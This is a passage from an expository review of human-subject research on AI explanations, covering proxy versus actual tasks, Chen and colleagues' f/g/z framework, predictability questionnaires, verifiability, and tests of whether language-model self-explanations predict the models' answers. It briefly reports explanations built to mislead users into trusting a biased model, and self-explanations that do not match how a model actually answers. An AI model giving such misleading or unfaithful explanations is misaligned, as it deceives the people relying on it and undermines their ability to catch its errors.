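People who saw recommendations with explanations were right 74% of the time, compared with 68% for people who saw recommendations alone (*F*(1, 2014) = 5.10, *p* = .02) and 46% for people without an AI. The gain from explanations is less certain than its *p*-value suggests because, judging by the 2,014 degrees of freedom, the researchers treated 2,016 answers from 84 people as independent. Only 19 of those people had no explanations. The comparison between examples and ingredient lists is sounder because it treats each person as one unit, though each person saw only about three wrong recommendations with each kind of explanation. The researchers repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the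 same main results.

Even with explanations, people did no better than if they had accepted every recommendation, which would have made them right 75% of the time.

### The proxy task supplies *f* and the actual task supplies *g*

In the proxy task, participants could see the true answer on the screen (*f* in Chen and colleagues' terms) and had to work out the AI's answer (*g*), while in the actual task they could see the AI's answer and had to work out the true one. Since there are only two possible answers, both tasks require participants to judge only whether the AI is wrong (*z*). A participant who recognised every mistake the AI made would score 100% on either task.

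Participants recognised the AI's mistakes much better in the actual task than in the proxy task. In the proxy task, they expected the AI to give the true answer on about 72% of the plates where it did and about 60% of the plates where it did not, a gap of 12 percentage points. In the actual task, people who saw examples accepted 78% of right recommendations and 37% of wrong ones, a gap of 41 points. For people who saw ingredient lists, the gap was 29 points. Participants in the proxy task matched the AI's answer on 64% of plates, but they would have matched it on 75% if they had ignored the explanations and given the true answer every time.

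The preferences may differ because an explanation can contain information about *f* as well as *g*. A participant who sees cream cheese and nuts on an ingredient list learns something about how fatty the meal is, provided the AI has recognised the food correctly. That helps someone who has to estimate the fat content, but not someone who can already see it. It would also explain why people performed poorly with ingredient lists when the AI was wrong, since the lists then gave them false information about the food. Examples allow a more direct check, because anyone can compare two photographs.

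Buçinca and colleagues offer another explanation, based on mental effort. People in the proxy task had to study the explanations to answer. The researchers suggest that they preferred the examples because they found the ingredient lists more demanding. People in the actual task could skip a demanding explanation and accept the recommendation, which would explain why they caught fewer errors with ingredient lists. It is less obvious why they also trusted those lists more, but the researchers suggest that an AI whose explanations took more thought may have seemed more competent. They did not ask about mental demand in the actual task, so this part of the explanation is untested.

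The researchers have some indirect evidence from eleven people, mostly graduate students, who did the actual task in person while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the examples and ten found them easier to understand, much like the people in the proxy task. The researchers suspect that talking made participants pay attention to explanations they might otherwise have skipped. But participants also accepted wrong recommendations more often with examples than with ingredient lists, the opposite of the online result. Because the group was small and came from a different population, it is hard to say how much of this came from thinking aloud.

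The experiment shows that a proxy task can give misleading results, but not how often this happens. It covers one topic, one simulated AI and two kinds of explanation. The reversal in trust comes from comparing two separate groups of online workers, one paid $2 and the other $5.

### Five questions about a model

Researchers can ask about *g* without having people predict whole outputs. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of experiments with users, describes several alternatives, including questions about which features a model uses and how a change in one feature affects its prediction. For a model that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, such questions might look like this:

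| Type of question | Example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | Which feature influences the model's predictions most? | *g*, across all defendants |
| Marginal effect | Do more earlier convictions make the model more likely to predict reoffending? | *g*, along one feature |
| What-if change | What change to this defendant's record would flip the prediction? | *g*, near one case |
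| Model output | What will the model predict for this defendant? | *g*, for one case |
| Model error | Is the model wrong about this defendant? | *z*, for one case |

Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, combined questions of this kind with a decision task. In one experiment, 782 people predicted whether defendants would reoffend within two years. In another, 561 people predicted whether an area of forest was mainly spruce or fir. In a pilot study, 83% of participants said they knew more about reoffending than about forests.

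Each person judged 32 cases, making a prediction, seeing the model's prediction, and then making a final prediction. The model was confident about some cases and unsure about others. One group saw no explanations. The other four groups each saw one kind of explanation: feature importance for the model as a whole, feature contribution (how far each feature of the case pushed the prediction towards one answer or the other), similar cases, or counterfactuals.

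After the 32 cases, participants answered questions testing their understanding of the model and rated how well they thought they understood it. Chen and colleagues classify the questions about influential features and marginal effects as tests of *g* and treat the final predictions as evidence about *z*.

In *Are Explanations Helpful?*, Wang and Yin tested whether each type of explanation improved people's understanding of the model, their awareness of when it was uncertain, and their calibrated trust, which is close to appropriate reliance. When people predicted reoffending, feature contribution explanations met more of these aims than the others did. Counterfactuals did not seem to improve calibrated trust, although some researchers think they resemble the way people explain their own decisions. When people predicted forest cover, many of the explanations met none of the aims.

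Wang and Yin later extended the comparison to three experiments and two models of different complexity. *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* reports the same contrast between familiar and unfamiliar tasks, and feature contribution kept its advantage in the familiar task even when the model was complex.

Familiarity could matter because people need something to compare an explanation with. If a model predicts reoffending mainly because a defendant is young, a participant can judge whether youth is a good enough reason. But if a model predicts spruce because of an area's elevation, most people have no opinion about whether that makes sense, so the explanation gives them no reason to doubt the prediction. It could still teach them about *g*, but it would do little to improve *z*ᴴ.

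The experiments can't establish that familiarity was the cause, since the two tasks also differ in their data, features and participants. People also reported their own familiarity, and they may feel that they know a lot about crime without being good at predicting it.

### Three models with the same most important feature

Questions about feature importance are easy to write and score, but they are a coarse test of *g*. Suppose three models predict reoffending only from the number of earlier convictions. Model A predicts that anyone with three or more will reoffend, model B anyone with six or more, and model C anyone with two or fewer. The most important feature is the same for all three models, even though their predictions differ.

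| Question | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which feature matters most? | Earlier convictions | Earlier convictions | Earlier convictions |
| Do more convictions make a prediction of reoffending more likely? | Yes | Yes | No |
| What is the prediction for someone with four convictions? | Will reoffend | Will not | Will not |

A participant who names earlier convictions as the most important feature is correct for all three models, even though A and C disagree about every defendant. The question about marginal effects distinguishes C from the other two, but not A from B. If 30 of 100 defendants have between three and five convictions, someone who mistakes model A for model B will answer both feature questions correctly but mispredict model A's output for those 30 defendants.

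Participants can also answer such questions correctly without learning anything about the model. Many people would guess, without seeing any predictions, that a model of reoffending relies on earlier convictions. The score of Wang and Yin's group without explanations shows how well people can do from guesses and experience of the model's predictions, so only a score above that level can be credited to an explanation.

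A participant may also just remember the answer from the screen. *Why not both?* (2023) had people answer nine multiple-choice questions covering five aspects of a model. People who had seen explanations were better at saying which features mattered overall than people who had seen only predictions. This didn't surprise the researchers, because the explanations contained that information. On questions about which features mattered in a particular case, nobody in three of the experiment's conditions answered correctly. The researchers argue that memory can't explain success on those questions, since the answer changes from case to case. So two questions about feature importance may test different things.

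Researchers can make the questions more precise by asking about a particular range of a feature. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026), participants worked with a model that predicts bicycle demand. They chose among five answers about how the model behaves in specific ranges. The researchers took the correct answers from the model's actual behaviour, so general beliefs about when people cycle would not be enough to answer correctly. Participants also chose, from six options, the range in which the model makes a substantial error. The paper reports these two scores separately from the accuracy of people's predictions, so it measures *g*, *z* and *f* separately. With one question of each kind, however, someone guessing would be right 20% of the time about the model's behaviour and 17% of the time about its errors.

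### Why people can feel that they understand

Asking people whether they understand the model is simpler still. After every plate in the actual task, Buçinca and colleagues asked participants how far they agreed that they understood how the AI had made its recommendation. Explanations raised the average rating from 3.67 to 3.84 on a five-point scale. Ratings did not differ significantly between examples and ingredient lists, although people overrode many more wrong recommendations when they saw examples. In Hase and Bansal's study, students' ratings did not detectably predict their test answers.

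The mismatch arises partly because the question does not specify what people are supposed to understand. A person who strongly agrees may mean that she knows which ingredients the AI recognised, that she could predict its next answer, or just that its recommendation seems sensible to her. The last is a belief about *f*. People also have little chance to find out that they are mistaken, because such tasks don't require them to predict the AI's next answer and then check their prediction.

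People can rate explanations as helpful while making worse decisions with them. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) describes an experiment on matching conference papers with suitable reviewers. Most people who saw highlighted text believed that it helped them, and explanations made people more confident, yet their decisions were significantly worse. The experiment used a proxy task and stand-in users, so real conference organisers may behave differently. Explanations can also be designed to mislead people. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times more when they saw misleading explanations than when they saw truthful ones that revealed the bias.

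### A questionnaire about predictability

Most questions about perceived understanding are ones that researchers wrote for a single experiment and never checked. In July 2026, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, published a more careful instrument. It measures how far a user *feels* able to predict what a system will do, so it concerns a person's confidence in her own *g*ᴴ. Users rate six statements from 1 to 7, and the score is the average. There are two statements for each of three aspects:

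- Epistemic predictability is whether the user has seen enough of the system, as in "I observed enough system responses to predict how the system behaves."
- Aleatory predictability is whether the system behaves regularly or at random, as in "There is a consistent pattern in the system's behavior."
- Effective predictability is whether the user feels able to predict the system in practice, as in "I can tell which responses the system will likely give."

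The researchers first asked 20 online workers what it means to understand an AI system, and most mentioned predictability unprompted. Another 20 described what it is like to feel able to predict one, and their answers suggested the three aspects. The researchers then wrote 60 statements and reduced them to six using expert reviews and interviews about how people interpreted the wording.

Researchers validated the scale with 200 people who used a system that classifies shapes. They mainly checked that answers to its six statements vary together as the theory predicts. The results supported treating the scale as either a single score or three related ones. A single question can't be checked this way because there are no other answers to compare it with. But the check does not show that people who feel able to predict a system actually can.

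Another study, also with 200 people, addressed that question using a system that classifies the sentiment of text. The researchers varied whether the system gave explanations and how random its answers were, then compared the questionnaire with how often people correctly predicted what the system would do. Explanations changed how predictable people found the system but not how well they predicted it. Making the answers more random worsened people's predictions, but they did not find the system any less predictable.

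The effect of explanations may come partly from the questionnaire. One of its six statements is "I can tell the reasons for the system's decisions." Someone who has just read a list of reasons has good reason to agree, even if she feels no better at predicting. If explanations raised that one rating by 1.2 points and did not change the other five, the average would still rise by 0.2.

### What ratings can add

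These results are a good argument against using ratings in place of tests, but Schuff and colleagues make a case for collecting both. In their sentiment study, people who rated the system as more predictable tended to predict it better, while people who trusted it more tended to predict it worse. Earlier mismatches between ratings and performance may therefore have arisen partly because researchers asked about trust or preference, which differ from the ability to predict a system. This can't explain every mismatch, since Buçinca and colleagues asked about understanding and still found one. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) also offers some support for ratings. It proposes a questionnaire on how explainable people find an AI agent, and the scores correlate with measures of how well people and the agent work together.

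People's feelings also affect what they do next. Schuff and colleagues compare perceived predictability to a finding by Deslauriers and colleagues about university classes. Students in classes with active exercises learned more than students in lectures but felt they had learned less, apparently because they mistook the extra effort for a lack of progress. A teacher who looked only at test results would not know why students disliked the class that taught them more. Similarly, people might refuse to use an explanation that is tiring to read, even if it helps them catch errors.

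Prediction tests and questionnaires are most useful when researchers give both to the same people. Someone who scores low on a prediction test may know that she can't predict the system and therefore check its answers, or she may wrongly believe that she can predict it. In the sentiment study, the test showed that randomness had made people's predictions worse, but only the questionnaire could show that they hadn't noticed.

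## The income experiment and the theory of the three concepts

Explanations improved people's scores in some of these experiments and made no difference, or did harm, in others. Chen and colleagues, who defined *f*, *g* and *z*, argue that much depends on what people already believe about the task. An explanation describes the model, so a loan officer can use it to judge an applicant only if she has some idea of who repays loans. They call such beliefs, which can be wrong, task-specific intuition. Other examples are the beliefs that older people tend not to reoffend and that a dark patch in a prostate scan may be a tumour. Being able to read a heatmap doesn't count, because that skill isn't specific to one task.

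Chen and colleagues support this view with a survey of earlier studies, a proof, and an experiment in which people predicted incomes.

### Which studies test which concept

For the survey, Chen and colleagues built on the one by Lai and colleagues. They kept studies that used explanations to improve people's understanding of a model and measured that understanding with something other than ratings. They give the total as 32, though their table lists 35. The table also records whether participants saw the model's prediction:

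| | Prediction shown | Prediction hidden | Mixed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All studies | 23 | 9 | 3 | 35 |
| Tests *f* | 16 | 1 | 3 | 20 |
| Tests *g* | 9 | 8 | 2 | 19 |
| Tests *z* | 17 | 1 | 2 | 20 |

(Many studies test more than one concept. The counts for *f*, *g* and *z* combine the table with lists in the paper's text, and may be off by one or two.)

Nearly every study that tests *f* also tests *z*, usually with the same answers. Only one study hid the prediction throughout when testing *f*, which is the arrangement that would distinguish the imagined participants Fay and Zoe.

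Nine studies are labeled as testing *g* with the prediction shown, but, as with the apartment experiment, the label describes the whole study and not each question. Hase and Bansal's experiment has this label, although its students predicted outputs they could not yet see. The text uses Wang and Yin's reoffending task as its example of a test of *f*, but an earlier version of the table marks that study as testing only *g* and *z*.

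### Measures that fit badly

In 2022, Chen and colleagues wrote that the three concepts cover "all existing quantitative measures" of understanding. In the final version, published in a journal in 2023, they changed "all" to "most".

The change was sensible because some experiments measure how quickly people decide, which isn't knowledge of *f*, *g* or *z*. Others ask people to check an answer against an explanation. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Emily Chen (not the Chacha Chen who led the survey) and colleagues (2018) asked participants whether an output was consistent with an input and a stated rationale. Suppose the rationale is "anyone with a missed payment will default", the file contains a missed payment, and the output is "default". The right response is "consistent" even if this applicant would repay, so the question isn't about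 *f*. It isn't quite about *g* either, because participants can already see the output, and the error they look for is a departure from the rule rather than from the truth.

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, the same team (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) later asked people to work out a response, to verify a suggested one, and to say whether a change in the input would change its correctness. Working out a response looks much like forward simulation, but the survey does not count a companion experiment by this team as a test of *g*.

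Chen and colleagues do count one exercise as a coarse test of *g*. In it, people saw explanations of which features a model used, then improved the model by removing features. To do this well, a person must also know which features ought to matter, which is knowledge of *f*. The three concepts are useful for asking what a score depends on, but a single score may depend on more than one of them.

### The diagrams and the "show" operator

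The theory uses causal diagrams, in which an arrow from A to B means that A affects B. One half of the diagram contains the facts about a case. There, *g* connects an applicant's file to the model's prediction, and *f* connects the file to the true outcome. The prediction and the outcome together determine whether the model is wrong. In the other half, a person's intuitions produce *f*ᴴ, *g*ᴴ and *z*ᴴ, which give her beliefs about the applicant, the prediction and the error. The halves share only the file, so the diagram doesn't guarantee that her beliefs are accurate unless the researchers add an assumption.

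When a person is shown the model's prediction, the "show" operator draws an arrow from the prediction to her belief about it and removes every other arrow into that belief, so she believes the prediction she sees. "Show" is similar to the "do" operator in standard causal diagrams, which fixes a variable at some value. In an emulation task, the person already knows the true answer, so Chen and colleagues treat it as if it had been shown to her. "Show" can also add other arrows and settle the direction of ambiguous links.

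The two conditions give four situations:

| | Prediction shown | Prediction hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Emulation task | She knows the truth and the prediction, so she knows whether the model is wrong | She knows the truth, but it is unclear whether her belief about the prediction or her belief about the error comes first |
| Discovery task | She knows the prediction, but it is unclear whether her belief about the truth or her belief about the error comes first | Any of her three beliefs could affect the others |

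### Better answers do not prove better error detection

Most advice experiments belong in the table's bottom left cell. Suppose loan officers decide 75 of 100 files correctly without explanations and 81 with them. The six extra correct decisions are also the six extra correct judgments of the model, because both are counted from the same answers. Researchers therefore can't conclude from this result that explanations improved the officers' decisions by helping them spot the model's errors.

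When the model wrongly predicts "repay", an officer might see that it relied on something irrelevant, conclude that it is wrong, and therefore answer "default". Or the explanation might draw her attention to a missed payment, leading her to conclude that the applicant will default and therefore that the model is wrong. She gives the same answer whichever conclusion she reaches first.

No analysis of the final answers can decide between these explanations, however large the experiment. Chen and colleagues also mention a third, in which seeing the prediction directly improves the officer's judgment of the applicant. To claim that better error detection caused better decisions, researchers must either add an assumption, such as that people's beliefs do not change during the experiment, or collect other data, for example by hiding some predictions.

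### What an explanation can add

Theorem 1, which covers hidden predictions, is that an explanation derived from *g* can improve *g*ᴴ. Without the explanation, the officer has only the file and her intuitions, and the diagram links neither to her knowledge of this model's answer. The explanation comes from the model, so it creates such a link. It may still not help a real person, because the theorem assumes someone who uses all her information rationally. Hase and Bansal's students had explanations of this kind, and in most conditions they showed no clear gain.

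Theorem 2 covers predictions on the screen. It is the claim that an explanation derived only from *g* cannot improve *f*ᴴ or *z*ᴴ beyond what the prediction has already done. In an emulation task there is nothing left to improve, because the person already knows the truth and the prediction. For a discovery task, the argument has three steps:

1. The explanation comes from *g*, so it contains nothing about the applicant's outcome that was not already in *g*.
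2. The prediction is the best answer *g* can give, so nothing else in *g* would lead to a better one.
3. A person with no intuitions about the task has nothing of her own to add, so her best policy is to follow the prediction, whether or not she sees an explanation.

If the model is right on 80 of 100 files, this person will be right on 80 at best. Together they can't beat the model alone, so complementary performance is impossible in a discovery task unless the person brings some knowledge of her own.

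Chen and colleagues illustrate this with an alien who understands no human language and has to sort articles by topic. The model labels an article "sports", and the explanation highlights the word "basketball", which is a meaningless string to the alien. The alien can learn that the model answers "sports" when the string appears, which improves *g*ᴴ, but it can't tell whether the article is about sport. If the article reports the bankruptcy of a company that makes basketballs, a human who sees the highlighted word may realise that the model has mistaken business news for sport, but the alien has no reason to suspect this.

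The alien can still learn something about topics. If the model is usually right, an alien who has learned how it labels articles could label new ones without seeing its predictions, and would often be right too. Both theorems concern a single case, but an appendix discusses learning over many cases. There, Chen and colleagues argue that people without intuitions can improve their knowledge of *f* only as far as *g* allows, which is consistent with what the alien could do.

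### The assumptions behind the proof

Theorem 2 applies only to explanations that come from *g* alone, such as feature weights and most counterfactuals. It doesn't apply to several of the surveyed studies, because their explanations included other information: similar past cases shown with their real outcomes, reasons written by a human expert, or the model's accuracy on past cases. Chen and colleagues recommend adding information about *f* and *z*. For hotel reviews, a reader might learn that the model is 90% accurate when "Chicago" is an important word.

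The prediction also has to be the best the model can give. This assumption is reasonable for yes-or-no predictions, since a developer who could get a better answer from the model would use it. But it does not fully support the claim about *z*, because the officer sees only "repay" or "default", and the model may also contain information about how likely that answer is to be wrong.

Suppose the model is right on 80 of 100 files. Its confidence is high on 60 files, of which it gets 57 right, and low on the other 40, of which it gets 23 right. If an officer with no knowledge of lending sees this confidence, she knows that 17 of the 20 errors are among the 40 low-confidence files. If she must choose between two answers, she should still follow every prediction, because even the low-confidence ones are right more often than not, so the corollary still holds. But she has learned something about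 *z*. With the factory game's payoffs (+4 cents for accepting good advice, −16 for bad), accepting every prediction would earn her nothing, while accepting only the high-confidence ones would earn 57 × 4 − 3 × 16 = 180 cents. Ten of the 35 studies in the survey by Chen and colleagues showed people the model's confidence, which the survey lists as a kind of explanation.

Finally, the proof requires that the person have no task-specific intuitions. This is stronger than Chen and colleagues' usual wording, "without assumptions about" such intuitions, which sounds like a condition on researchers. Real loan officers have intuitions, so the theorem doesn't predict that explanations will fail in an experiment that ignores them. It does mean that when people with explanations do better than either they or the model would alone, the explanation of *g* can't be the whole reason.

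### How intuitions and explanations can work together

People can use their intuitions to judge from an explanation whether a prediction is wrong. They may object to the feature the model used, which Chen and colleagues call a judgment of relevance. For example, they may doubt a prediction that a defendant will reoffend if the model based it on race. They may also accept the feature but object to the direction of its effect, which Chen and colleagues call a judgment of mechanism. For example, a model that predicts reoffending because a defendant is well educated seems to have the relationship backwards.

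Such doubts help only if the model is wrong more often in those cases. "Chicago" in the hotel reviews is a good example, because Chen and colleagues use it in two incompatible ways. They first present it as a word that people rightly consider irrelevant, so a prediction based on it is more likely to be wrong. Later they explain that it is useful because the fake reviews were all about Chicago hotels, and people who invent a review tend to leave out details such as the neighbourhood. A reader who rejected predictions because they relied on "Chicago" would then reject good ones. She would learn about *f* if she revised her intuition instead, which Chen and colleagues describe as another way for explanations to help.

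### Predicting incomes from two features

The income experiment was meant to show that intuitions change how people respond to the same information. Its 242 participants, recruited online, each judged whether the people in eight profiles earned more than $50,000 a year. Each profile had two features, education and age. The researchers wrote the "AI" predictions themselves instead of using a real model, and an explanation highlighted the feature that had supposedly led to each prediction.

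One group of 136 people saw the features by name. For the other group, of 106 people, the researchers replaced the names with "feature A" and "feature B" and the values with numbers such as 0.85 and 0.13, to remove any intuitions people had about the features.

Before starting, people in the named group answered questions about their intuitions. Seventy of them believed both that education matters more than age (relevance) and that income rises with each (mechanism). Each profile set the two features against each other by describing either someone aged 23 to 26 with a master's degree or someone aged 46 to 49 with only a middle-school education. A person with both intuitions would expect the young graduate to earn more than $50,000 and the older person to earn less.

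The researchers combined expected and unexpected predictions with both explanations. Each of the 70 people saw two profiles of each kind, which makes 140 answers per row:

| Prediction | Highlighted feature | Fits relevance? | Fits mechanism? | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | Education | Yes | Yes | 90.71% |
| Expected | Age | No | No | 83.57% |
| Unexpected | Age | No | Yes | 25.00% |
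| Unexpected | Education | Yes | No | 22.14% |

For example, if the AI predicts a high income for a 24-year-old graduate and highlights her age, it has picked the less important feature and implied that being young raises income.

The gaps between expected and unexpected predictions are large (*t* = 14.25 and *t* = 15.01 for the two comparisons with the top row, both *p* < 0.001), but they reveal little about explanations. As Chen and colleagues point out, someone who never looked at the highlighting would also reject the prediction that a graduate earns less than a person who left school early.

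The top two rows have the same predictions and the same average ages, and differ only in the highlighted feature. Unless it is due to chance, the drop in agreement from 90.71% to 83.57% (*t* = 2.44, *p* = 0.017) must therefore come from the explanation. The drop is ten answers, from 127 agreements to 117. Eight of the ten came from the young graduates, which makes sense because youth is an especially strange reason for a high income. Just before the task, the researchers had also asked these people which feature mattered more, which may have encouraged them to compare the highlighting with their own answer.

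The bottom two rows also have the same predictions and differ only in the highlighted feature. The researchers didn't test the difference between their results, which is only four answers out of 140. Once people disagreed with a prediction, the reason given for it seems to have mattered little.

### A column of standard deviations

The anonymised group agreed with 70.64% of predictions and the named group with 54.32% (*t* = 7.29, *p* < 0.001). Chen and colleagues conclude that people without intuitions tend to rely on the AI.

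An appendix table appears to contradict this. It lists the anonymised group's agreement for each of the eight items. Every figure is below 50%, and the average is about 45%. If these figures were right, the anonymised group would have agreed less than the named group. The latest version still contains the mismatch.

The figures in the table match standard deviations, which measure how much answers vary, and can't be agreement rates. Each of the 106 people answered each item once, so an agreement rate of 40.75%, the first figure, would mean that 43.2 people agreed. If 84 people agreed, and agreement counts as 1 and disagreement as 0, the sample standard deviation is 0.4075. The other seven figures also correspond to whole numbers of people in this way, and the agreement rates recovered from all eight average exactly 70.64%. So the text is almost certainly right, and the table contains the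 wrong column.

The recovered rates also show that anonymising the features removed people's intuition about relevance but not their intuition about mechanism. People agreed with the AI about equally often whether it highlighted feature A (70%) or feature B (71%), so they had no intuition about which was more relevant. But they agreed with about 78% of predictions when a high value of the highlighted feature went with a high income, or a low value with a low income, and with only about 64% when the two went in opposite directions. They seem to have assumed that a higher value of any feature means a higher income.

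The main comparison also depends on the choice of items. Half of the eight predictions were unexpected, so someone in the named group who ignored the AI and relied on her intuitions would agree with 50% of them. Judging by the table, if the researchers had used only expected predictions, the 70 people with both intuitions would have agreed with about 87%, well above the anonymised group's rate. So people without intuitions agree with a model more than other people do when many of its predictions look wrong to those other people, but not always.

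### Agreement without a right answer

Chen and colleagues call the comparison between the two explanations of expected predictions an ideal test of whether explanations improve people's understanding of model error. The results show that an explanation changed what people believed about error, but they can't show that their understanding improved. The researchers invented the profiles, so the people in them have no recorded income, and neither *f* nor *z* has a value. Agreement measures *z*ᴴ, but there is no *z* to compare it with.

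Whether the ten extra rejections were good judgment depends on how often a real model would be wrong when it highlighted age. If its predictions for such profiles were right 80% of the time, rejecting ten of them would on average turn eight right answers into wrong ones and two wrong answers into right ones. If they were right 30% of the time, rejecting them would clearly produce more right answers. With real records, researchers could count rejections separately for right and wrong predictions. The experiment supports the narrower claim that people who hold an intuition apply it to explanations. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it does not directly test their theorems.

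### Explanations that let people check the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposes a simpler condition for success: an explanation helps a person make a decision to the extent that it lets her verify the AI's answer.

In their main example, an AI says that a maze has a path from the entrance to the exit and draws it. Finding a path may take a long search, but following a drawn one takes seconds, so a person can accept the answers with valid paths and spend her time on the rest. This can work even if the AI is less accurate than she is. The check can only confirm a "yes", because a drawn path that runs through a wall doesn't prove that no other path exists.

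Small changes to the question can remove the benefit. Suppose a maze has three exits and the AI names the one nearest the entrance. Fok and Weld expect that drawing the path to that exit would not help, because a person would still have to find the other two paths to compare them. Drawing the shortest path to each exit should help. They haven't tested either prediction.

The type of explanation matters less than what a person can do with it. If an AI says Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence saying so in a reliable encyclopedia, a person can confirm the answer from that sentence. Highlighted phrases in a film review don't establish whether the critic liked the film, because the AI may have picked out the praise and missed the verdict at the end. The AI can also reach a correct answer for a bad reason, and a person who spots the bad reason may reject the answer.

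Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments, with these outcomes:

| Did explanations allow verification? | Did people and AI together beat both? | Results |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 21 |
| No | Yes, but they also did so with only predictions and confidence scores | 3 |
| Yes | Yes | 5 |

The pattern fits their account perfectly, but they classified the explanations themselves after the outcomes had been published. They also describe verification as a matter of degree, and knowing that an explanation helped makes it easier to place it on the helpful side of the line.

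Verification tells a person whether the AI is right (*z*), but when the AI is wrong she may still not know the answer. Fok and Weld imagine two people sorting images into 1,000 categories with an AI that is right only 10% of the time, but whose explanations let them see exactly when it is right. Avery is 80% accurate alone and Blake 50%. Both accept the AI's answer when it is right and otherwise decide for themselves, so Avery should score 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% and Blake 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%. They know *z* equally well, so the difference between their scores comes entirely from how well they know *f*.

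Fok and Weld use this example to criticise measures of appropriate reliance, under which Avery and Blake would score almost equally well. They also object to judging reliance by whether the AI turned out to be right. Two loan applicants with identical files may get the same recommendation, and one may repay while the other defaults. By that standard, a person who follows the advice both times would have relied on it appropriately once and inappropriately once, though she had no way to tell the cases apart. They prefer to ask whether she followed the AI when it was more likely than she was to be right.

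### Where the two accounts differ

Chen and colleagues agree with Fok and Weld that an accurate description of how the model works is not enough, and that the person also has to know something about the task. Even the maze path is useless to someone who doesn't know that paths can't cross walls. Chen and colleagues define task-specific intuition broadly enough to include this knowledge, so the maze example doesn't contradict their theorems.

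But the theorems leave out effort. They concern a person who makes full use of her information. She would solve the maze without help, so a drawn path wouldn't help her. For Fok and Weld, the path's whole benefit is that it saves effort. They also care less about whether an explanation is faithful to the model, because a path helps even if the AI found its answer another way. Chen and colleagues' judgments of relevance and mechanism, however, depend on knowing what the model used.

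Their main disagreement is about how often intuitions reveal errors. Fok and Weld accept that a person can sometimes catch a bad prediction because the reason given for it is bad, as when a model diagnoses lung cancer from a mark outside the lung. But they think this is rare, because most wrong predictions come with plausible reasons. The income experiment can't settle the question, since it had no wrong predictions to catch. Highlighting "education" also doesn't let anyone check what a person earns.

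The two accounts also suggest different remedies for the hotel reviews, where explanations never brought people up to the model's accuracy. Chen and colleagues blame a lack of useful intuitions, so a designer might teach readers what fake reviews look like or tell them which highlighted words go with errors. If Fok and Weld are right, better highlighting won't help much, because nothing in a review proves that its author stayed at the hotel. A designer would need to supply outside evidence, such as a booking record.

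## Predicting a language model's answers from its explanations

A film-review classifier can answer only "positive" or "negative", so researchers can mark any prediction of its answer as right or wrong. A language model that writes free text has no fixed set of answers. Someone who knows how it summarises news may correctly predict that its summary of an article about the Paris Olympics will mention the opening ceremony, but she can't predict the wording. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that a model may also answer the same question differently on different runs and explain itself differently each time.

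For free text, *g*(*x*) is therefore a range of possible outputs, some more likely than others, and *g*ᴴ(*x*) is the range a person expects. She can understand the model well even if she can't predict its exact output.

Most researchers avoid this problem by asking the language model questions with only a few possible answers, usually "yes" and "no". The model answers one question and explains its answer, and people then predict its answers to related questions. This is counterfactual simulation, as in Hase and Bansal's film-review experiment, except that the model writes the explanation itself, which researchers call a self-explanation.

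A language model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next, which limits how accurately anyone can predict its answers. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked two models the same questions many times. Judging by their figures, someone who always predicted each model's most likely answer would still be wrong about 6% of the time for one model and 3% for the other.

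### Scoring an explanation by the answers it implies

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, turned this idea into a test. (The lead author is Yanda Chen, not the Chacha Chen who named *f*, *g* and *z*.) For yes-or-no questions, it has four steps:

1. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, both now old, answers a question and explains its answer.
2. Language models read the explanation and write ten new questions that it seems likely to settle.
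3. People infer from the explanation how the model will answer each new question, or mark the question as one the explanation doesn't settle.
4. The researchers put the new questions to the model and compare its answers with people's inferences.

For example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, because most people in Morocco are Muslim and pork is uncommon there. A reader would expect GPT-4 to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it answered that pork belly is not hard to find.

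Simulation precision is the share of inferences that match the model's answers, counting only the questions that the explanation settles. Suppose a model answers that eagles can fly and gives the reason "all birds can fly". Six new questions might go like this:

| New question | Answer the explanation implies | Model's answer | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can sparrows fly? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can owls fly? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
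| Can parrots fly? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can penguins fly? | Yes | No | No |
| Can ostriches fly? | Yes | No | No |
| Do eagles lay eggs? | None | Yes | Left out |

Precision is 3/5, or 60%, even though the model answered every question correctly. If it had claimed that penguins and ostriches fly, its precision would have been 100%. A person who ignored the explanation and gave the true answers would have predicted the model perfectly. So precision measures whether the model behaves as its explanation implies, which differs from how well a person could predict the model by any available means.

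Simulation generality measures how varied the settled questions are. It is one minus the average similarity between pairs of these questions. One way to measure similarity is to divide the number of words two questions share by the number of different words they contain. Ignoring "can", the questions about sparrows and owls contain three different words and share one, "fly", so their similarity is 1/3. Every pair among the five has this similarity, so generality is 2/3. An explanation that humans don't eat meat would apply to more varied questions than one that Muslims don't eat pork. Yanda Chen and colleagues found almost no correlation between generality and precision.

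On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that each take several facts to answer, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4. When the researchers made a model justify the answer it had rejected, precision fell from 83% to 38%, so the test can detect bad explanations. People's ratings of how plausible an explanation was barely correlated with its precision (0.012), though different raters' scores correlated with one another (0.388).

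Average precision was 79.8%, but nobody made predictions without an explanation, so we can't tell how much the explanations helped. The models answered 75.9% of the original StrategyQA questions correctly on average. If the new questions were about as hard, someone who knew all the true answers would have matched the models' answers about 76% of the time without reading any explanations.

### Whether turtles outlive sharks

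One of the original questions was whether a monkey would outlive a human on average. The model answered no, explaining that monkeys live about 20 years and humans about 80. One of the new questions was "Can turtles outlive sharks?"

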